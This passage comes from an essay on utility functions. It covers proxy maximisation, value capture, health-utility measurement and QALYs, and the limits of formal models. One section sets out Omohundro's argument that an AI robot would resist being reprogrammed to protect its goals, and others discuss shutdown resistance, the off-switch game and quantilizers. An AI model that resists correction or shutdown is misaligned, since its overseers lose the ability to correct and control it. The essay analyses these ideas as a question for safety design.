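- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than if we had done nothing.

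Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). It would also hold for a university department that pursues publication counts if no number of trivial papers could make up for losing all the significant ones. The results concern only the end state of maximising, so they don't show how soon the harm begins.

Neth describes true value with a utility function, but Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, and this ranking may leave some pairs of states unranked. The woman who can't rank law against music can still know that she would be worse off without friends, whatever the salary. The case against maximising a proxy therefore doesn't depend on her having a utility function.

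### Adopting the measure as a value

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person still knows what she wants and can see the robot going wrong. She might not notice the problem if she had come to want what the proxy measures. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) studies cases in which a person or group adopts a value from outside, often a simplified measure, without adapting it to their own situation.

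Nguyen's first example is a couple who went on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. The couple wore Fitbits, which count steps, and turned down the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear score for steps but none for the opera.

Nguyen also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Students once chose a school by reading about its mission, visiting it and asking what they wanted from a legal career. After *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, most students seemed to care directly about the rank. Many schools abandoned missions that didn't count towards their rank, such as serving poor minority communities nearby. Nguyen considers the students a clear case of value capture. He thinks the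 administrators may have kept their values and responded to pressure, because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants.

People can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a number of steps each day, then ask after a few months whether she feels better and drop the target if she doesn't. She is captured if she answers that question by checking her step count. She may not notice, because people can keep describing their values in the old way while they apply them differently. Nguyen's example is an academic who still says he pursues truth but judges each of his articles by its citations.

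Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong, since clear targets motivate people and large joint efforts such as vaccination campaigns need them. He objects that standard values often fit a particular person badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. He changed his aim to climbing elegantly and began to enjoy it. If he had cared only about the scale, his misery would have given him no reason to change his goal.

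### Is only the wrong function to blame?

A defender of utility functions can reply that these cases show the danger of maximising the wrong function. If the school maximised √x + √y instead of √x, it would choose the even split. Someone maximising a function with a large enough gap between no Earths and one would reject Cowen's bet. The reply is mathematically correct, and it refutes the view that maximising is harmful whatever the function.

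Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who has to choose a utility function. A broad function might include everything we value, but nobody can write it down and use it, while a narrow one that we can write down will be a proxy for what we value. A designer who is unsure which function is right can build that uncertainty into the machine, but she still has to decide which functions it should consider. If a person's preferences have gaps, there may be no single right function.

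The utility function of someone who obeys the axioms could favour almost anything, as Shah's twitching robot showed. This is a problem for a response Neth considers, that nobody needs to write the function down because anyone who obeys the axioms already maximises one.

Another response is to look for better measures. Nguyen thinks this is unlikely to work for people who adopt an institution's measures as their own values, because institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. His example, from the historian Theodore Porter, is the hide, an old English unit for the amount of land needed to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so it reflected what mattered to farmers better than the acre does. But only people who knew the area could say how large a hide was, so a distant administration could not use it.

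Getting the function nearly right may not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that is correct except that it also gives a small reward to a means of reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps for another chance. An agent that pursues the goal averages roughly 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for each step spent at the means, the agent can score more by staying there and never reaching the goal.

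Still, a proxy can be the best option when the true utility function is hard to work out. In Neth's example, maximising the true function gives a utility of about 6.64, compared with 4.25 for maximising the proxy. If working out the true function used up 3 units of utility, only 3.64 would be left, so the proxy would be better. Someone who started at 4 would gain by maximising the proxy, but someone who started at 6 would lose utility either way and should do neither.

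### When it matters how hard we maximise

Much of the harm from a proxy comes from pushing it too far. The school that stops at eight hours of maths loses only 0.23 compared with the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can reliably improve things if the proxy tracks the attributes that matter most at the moment, and if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy. For the school, an extra hour of maths is worth more than an extra hour of music until each has five hours, so the school should stop adding maths there.

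Neth objects that this remedy requires us to measure the things we couldn't measure when we settled for a proxy. He prefers the less demanding rule of pursuing the best proxy we have and stopping when things get worse, which requires us to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the damage may appear late or have another cause. The rule is also little use to people who now judge success by the proxy itself. Neth thinks AI increases the danger because developers optimise systems heavily and deploy them widely, and a system might resist being switched off.

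Stopping early doesn't prevent every harm. Playing Cowen's game even once carries a 49% chance of ending the world. The failure Yuan feared most was a father acting on a theory that tells him to neglect his daughter, and even moderate neglect is bad for her. Value capture can also do harm without extreme effort, since a person who walks a sensible distance every day may have stopped asking whether she would rather swim.

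## When is a utility function a useful tool?

People can avoid much of this harm by using a utility function for one limited purpose and remembering what it leaves out. Decision analysts use utility functions to compare a few options, economists to predict purchases, theorists to prove what an ideal agent would do, and philosophers to interpret behaviour. A function that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly.

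### Deciding whether to have surgery

Suppose a woman with a heart condition can either go on living with it or have an operation that offers a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Let full health have a utility of 1, death a utility of 0, and life with the condition a utility of c. The operation has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so it is better than living with the condition exactly when c is below 0.9.

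The arithmetic is easy, but it replaces a frightening question with a narrower one. If every way of asking puts c between 0.5 and 0.7, surgery is better and she doesn't need a more exact number. If one way of asking gives 0.80 and another gives 0.92, she knows which judgement needs more thought.

Health researchers mostly measure the utility of a health condition in three ways. On a rating scale, people mark a point on a line from death to perfect health. In a standard gamble between full health and death, they state what chance of full health would make the gamble as good as living with the condition for certain. In a time trade-off, they state how many healthy years would be as good as a longer life with the condition. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of someone who finds 7 healthy years as good as 10 years with frequent headaches, so life with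 the headaches has a utility of 0.7.

The standard gamble adds little here because it is nearly the same question she already faces. If she would need a 92% chance of full health to accept a risk of death, then c = 0.92 just restates that she would refuse this operation. The time trade-off instead values her condition by how many years of life she would give up to be healthy. The standard gamble is more useful when an operation has several possible results, because she can value each one separately and then combine them.

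### How much do the methods disagree?

Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles and found a strong tendency for rating scales to give the lowest values and standard gambles the highest. These are the average values that healthy volunteers gave to angina, chest pain caused by heart disease:

| Condition | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
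|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina | 0.718 | 0.832 | 0.903 |
| Severe angina | 0.354 | 0.555 | 0.707 |

The operation is better by every method for severe angina, but for moderate angina it is better by the first two methods and slightly worse by the standard gamble.

The choice of method can matter even more to a health service. Many services compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply years of life by the utility of the person's health. Suppose a treatment costs $40,000 and replaces ten years of moderate angina with ten years of full health. It gains 2.82 QALYs by the rating scale, 1.68 by the time trade-off and 0.97 by the standard gamble, so the cost per QALY is about $14,000, $24,000 or $41,000. A service that pays up to $30,000 per QALY would fund the treatment if researchers had measured utility by either of the first two methods, but reject it if they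 had used the standard gamble.

Differences between people don't explain the whole gap. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, put both kinds of trade-off to the same 97 students, who were asked to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. For three states of ill health, the time trade-off gave averages of 0.665, 0.605 and 0.390, and the standard gamble gave 0.750, 0.706 and 0.518. All three gaps are larger than 0.05, a difference that can matter clinically according to a suggestion cited by Betts, Rane and colleagues (2020) in *Utility value estimates in cardiovascular disease*.

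The methods give different values, but it is less certain which methods give higher ones. Cancer patients in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* gave every health state a lower value on a visual scale than in a standard gamble. But Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, pooled earlier results and found no support for the common view that rating scales give lower values than time trade-offs. The values also depend on whom researchers ask. Morimoto and Fukui report that patients value life with their own disease more highly than healthy volunteers do, perhaps because patients adapt in ways that outsiders don't expect.

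Lipman and colleagues attribute the gap between the trade-offs to the patterns in prospect theory. If a person takes life with the illness as her starting point, she sees death in the standard gamble as a loss and demands a high chance of full health to risk it. Ignoring any distortion of probabilities, their correction is

c = p / [p + λ(1 − p)],

where p is the chance of full health at which she is indifferent and λ is how much more a loss counts than a gain. The median λ among the students was 2. Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.9 then has a c of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82, not 0.9.

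They also corrected for distorted probabilities and for the way people value extra years. The two methods then gave averages within 0.04 of each other for all three states, and the differences were not statistically significant. But when they fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of measuring each student's pattern directly, a clear gap between the methods remained. The corrected values were also very low, with the mildest state falling to about 0.5, compared with 0.876 in the official Dutch figures.

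Even with a reliable correction, it would be hard to decide whether the woman's extra weight on losses is a mistake or part of what she cares about. If she is indifferent at exactly 90%, the two options are equal under the uncorrected number, but surgery is clearly better under the corrected one. A doctor who uses the corrected number assumes that the extra weight is a mistake, though Lipman and colleagues do not claim that it is irrational.

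### Small worlds

The surgery calculation leaves out almost everything in the woman's life. Leonard Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took the first to its extreme would have to choose one policy for every situation she might meet in the rest of her life. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way, so people have to isolate small problems and solve them separately.

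An outcome in a small world is itself a gamble in a larger one. A man choosing a car can treat owning it as an outcome, although what owning it will be like depends on things he doesn't yet know. "Full health" likewise covers many possible lives. Treating it as a single outcome does no harm if the number a patient gives it already reflects those possibilities. It causes trouble if the choice affects something she left out, such as whether she will be in hospital during her daughter's wedding.

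Savage had no general rule for finding a good small world. He also showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give probabilities that conflict with those of the larger world. But the woman can test her small world by adding something she left out. Suppose 3 in 100 patients survive the operation but have a stroke that paralyses one side of the body, so only 87 recover fully. Morimoto and Fukui report an average time trade-off value of 0.32 for this kind of paralysis. The operation is then worth 0.87 + 0.03 × 0.32 ≈ 0.88. If c is 0.83, surgery is still better, so leaving out the stroke doesn't change her choice.

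### Predicting what people buy

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman used his example of the billiards player to defend models with unrealistic assumptions. He argued that economists should judge a model by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain. For example, we can predict where a tree will have most leaves by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as possible, even though leaves don't do this.

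A simple model of demand works in the same way. Suppose a shopper has $60 a week to divide between coffee and everything else. If she spends s dollars on coffee at a price of p per cup, her utility is

½ ln(s/p) + ½ ln(60 − s).

This is highest when s is 30, whatever the price, so she buys 10 cups a week at $3 each and 6 at $5. A utility function this simple may be enough for an economist who wants to know how a tax will affect coffee sales.

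In the comments under *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a defender of utility-function models listed some of their less obvious predictions, such as that rent control causes shortages and that subsidies for buyers raise prices. A critic replied that the basic prediction, that people buy less when prices rise, is trivial. The critic also objected that the standard argument against minimum wages ignores many factors and lacks evidence, so some of the listed successes are disputed.

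Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a falling demand curve is weak evidence for a utility function. A shopper who divides $60 at random between coffee and everything else spends $30 on coffee on average, so she buys an average of 10 cups at $3 and 6 at $5. A shopper who maximises utility could buy the same amounts, and a model of either shopper would then predict a coffee shop's average sales equally well.

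The difference appears when an economist uses the function for something else. After the price rises from $3 to $5, the first shopper would need about $17 more a week to be as well off as before. For the random shopper, that figure is meaningless because she never had the preferences it measures. Friedman himself thought that a theory should specify where it works. In his essay, the usual formula for falling bodies works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Similarly, a function that fits coffee sales may fail for gambles, where more flexible models predicted people's choices better in large-scale tests.

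### Proving what an ideal agent would do

Theorists use utility functions because they can draw exact conclusions from them. Suppose a robot's utility is the total number of books it catalogues. It expects to catalogue 1,000 more if its owner leaves it alone, and none if she reprogrammes it to clean floors. It judges both futures by its present utility function, so it would give up cataloguing as many as 999 of those books to prevent the change. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their utility functions for this reason.

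The conclusion holds only if the robot foresees the change and can prevent it. Its utility function must also cover what happens afterwards and give no weight to the owner's wishes. If it loses 2,000 units of utility by resisting, it will let her reprogramme it. If its function counts only the books it catalogues today and she plans to change it tonight, it has no reason to resist. The argument doesn't apply to a robot that catalogues books out of something like habit, without comparing futures.

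This makes the argument useful to a designer, who can see which assumptions to change. It is much weaker as a forecast of what an actual machine will do, because we would need evidence that the machine meets the assumptions. A more formal theory also isn't necessarily more accurate. Behaviourism in psychology was more formal than everyday talk about beliefs and desires, but it arguably described people less well.

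### Interpreting a system by its goals

Daniel Dennett described the interpretive use as the intentional stance. To take this stance towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if its beliefs are true. Someone playing against a chess program can predict, without knowing anything about its code, that it will save its queen.

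Dennett thought we should ascribe goals only where doing so improves our predictions. He gave the example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The description fits everything the lectern does, but it doesn't improve our predictions, because we already knew the lectern would stay where it was. Functions that assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does have the same fault.

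When the stance fails, we can switch to another. If a chess program gives away its queen for nothing, its owner might look for a fault in the code, and so explain the program by its design. A rule describes some behaviour better than a goal does. "She never lies" is a short and reliable description of an honest woman, but a utility function that made her refuse every profitable lie would be complicated.

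We also seldom need numbers to take the intentional stance. If a man is running towards a station, we can predict that he will take the shorter path by assuming he wants to catch the train. Utilities help only when we want to predict a trade-off, such as whether he would leave his suitcase behind to catch the train. Some philosophers also deny that predictive success is all there is to having goals. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of a bank machine, which doesn't have goals even though we could describe it as a tireless teller.

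### Stating which function we mean

People often talk past each other because they mean different things by "utility function". Ozzie Gooen, who works on software for estimating values, has proposed several distinctions. A terminal function describes what someone ultimately cares about, while a proximal one scores particular things, such as an average headache or a relative's smile. He also separates functions by where they come from:

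- A descriptive function is a direct guess at someone's preferences.
- An empirical function comes from applying an algorithm to data.
- A prescriptive function is an observer's estimate of what someone's preferences should be.
- An operational function is part of a program that optimises it.

The woman's answer to the time trade-off gives part of a descriptive, proximal function. If her doctor raises the number because he expects her to get used to angina, he is using a prescriptive one, and he should tell her so. Gooen also suggests labelling a function by how much thought went into it, from a first impression to the equivalent of 1,000 hours of research or more. He warns that people who publish their functions may change them to look better, for instance by seeming purely selfless.

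These distinctions help us assess some worries about utility functions. A reader objected to Gooen's plan to write such functions into programs, because a machine that maximised one fixed goal could be extremely dangerous. Gooen agreed that this would be frightening, but pointed out that a list of estimates of past charity projects' value is also a partial utility function. A donor can consult such a list and still make her own decisions.

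Valentine (2017), in *In praise of fake frameworks*, recommends using ways of seeing the world that are probably wrong in some important way, as long as we remember that they are "fake". Yudkowsky used the word in almost the opposite way, since his fake utility functions are formulas that people sincerely offer as the whole of value.

Valentine gives the example of a road map, which treats roads as basic things. Remembering that roads are made of atoms doesn't help anyone cross a city. The Enneagram, a personality system that sorts people into nine types, once helped Valentine see a father's sternness as affection. Valentine now doubts that the types match any natural groups and mostly doesn't use them, but has kept the insight.

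Valentine recommends keeping the framework in a mental "sandbox", which means believing in it while using it but never taking it seriously. Valentine admits to having no better answer for how to do this safely, and used to cling to every framework. The evidence for the method is mostly personal experience, and Nguyen's example of a couple with step counters shows how easily a useful measure can become a value. Writing down a utility function's limits in advance is therefore safer than relying on remembering them.

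### Keeping several functions in play

Someone who isn't sure which utility function is right can give each one a probability. In the surgery decision, suppose the woman thinks c is either 0.80 or 0.92, and gives 0.92 a probability of q. Life with the condition then has an average utility of 0.80 + 0.12q, so surgery is better unless q is above 5/6, or about 83%. If she refuses surgery and c is really 0.80, she loses 0.10 in utility, five times the 0.02 she loses if she has surgery and c is really 0.92.

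The calculation also shows how much she could gain by thinking longer. If she considers the two values of c equally likely, surgery is the better choice and gives her 0.90. If she could learn the true value first, she would be equally likely to choose surgery or refuse it, for an average of (0.90 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.91. Knowing c for certain would therefore gain her only 0.01, the same as a one-percentage-point better chance of surviving the operation with full health.

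Averaging works here because both functions put death at 0 and full health at 1. Without shared fixed points, she would need another way to make the scales comparable. She could instead accept only a choice that every function supports, as with the sets of functions for incomplete preferences, but she would then have no answer yet because the two functions disagree.

Uncertainty can also make a machine more likely to accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing her 20 units of harm. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot first gives her the chance to switch it off, and she knows whether the action is good, she will do so only when the action would cause harm. Waiting then has an expected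 value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does not disable the switch.

If the owner decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better by acting at once. It also has less reason to wait as it grows more certain of what she wants. If its designers left the right function out of its list, it may become certain of a wrong one.

### Limiting how hard we maximise

Jessica Taylor proposed a different safeguard in 2016, a quantilizer, which chooses a fairly good action at random instead of the best one. It needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a competent person would take it. The rule has three steps:

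1. Choose a fraction q, such as 10%.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility, and keep the top ones that together make up q of the base distribution's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

Suppose a city asks for 1,000 traffic plans of the kind its engineers normally write, and scores them by average journey time. One plan has the best score because it removes every pedestrian crossing. A maximiser would choose it for certain. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing that plan.

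In general, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The average harm from anything the score ignores can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody knows which actions cause it. With q = 10%, the city accepts up to ten times the ordinary risk in return for a better plan. A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee, and at q = 0.1% the city again chooses the single top plan.

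The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the engineers' ordinary plans are often dangerous, a limit of ten times the ordinary risk doesn't make the procedure safe. The risk also grows with repeated use, so if the city ran the procedure 100 times with a 1% chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A quantilizer also can't find a brilliant plan that the engineers would never have written.

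### Working conditions

Before relying on a utility function, its user should be able to name the outcomes it covers, the range in which it applies, the source of its numbers, the result of changing them, and what would lead her to drop it. The woman with moderate angina might write this:

| Condition | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Outcomes covered | Full health, life with angina, and death, but not the recovery period or the effect on her family |
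| Range | This operation, if she can otherwise expect to live for about ten years |
| Source of the numbers | Her own answers: 0.83 by time trade-off, 0.92 by standard gamble |
| Result of changing them | Surgery is better at 0.83 and worse at 0.92, with the switch at 0.90 |
| Reasons to drop the model | A new treatment, a different prognosis, or a fear that the three outcomes leave out |

The range matters because her numbers may not carry over to other cases. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that the usual QALY model assumes people would give up the same proportion of their remaining life for better health, however long they have left. But someone who would give up about 20 months out of ten years to be free of angina might refuse to give up any of her last six months. The model also assumes that people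 don't mind risk to their length of life, and studies of gambles over survival consistently find otherwise.

The last row is the hardest to fill in honestly. If the woman still recoils from an operation that comes out best in her calculation, she could be making a mistake under stress, or she could care about something she never gave a number. She can look for that missing concern by asking what would make her accept. If she would agree to the same operation a month later, after her daughter's wedding, she should add the date to the outcomes and calculate again. If no change in the numbers would persuade her, she should stop using them to make this decision.
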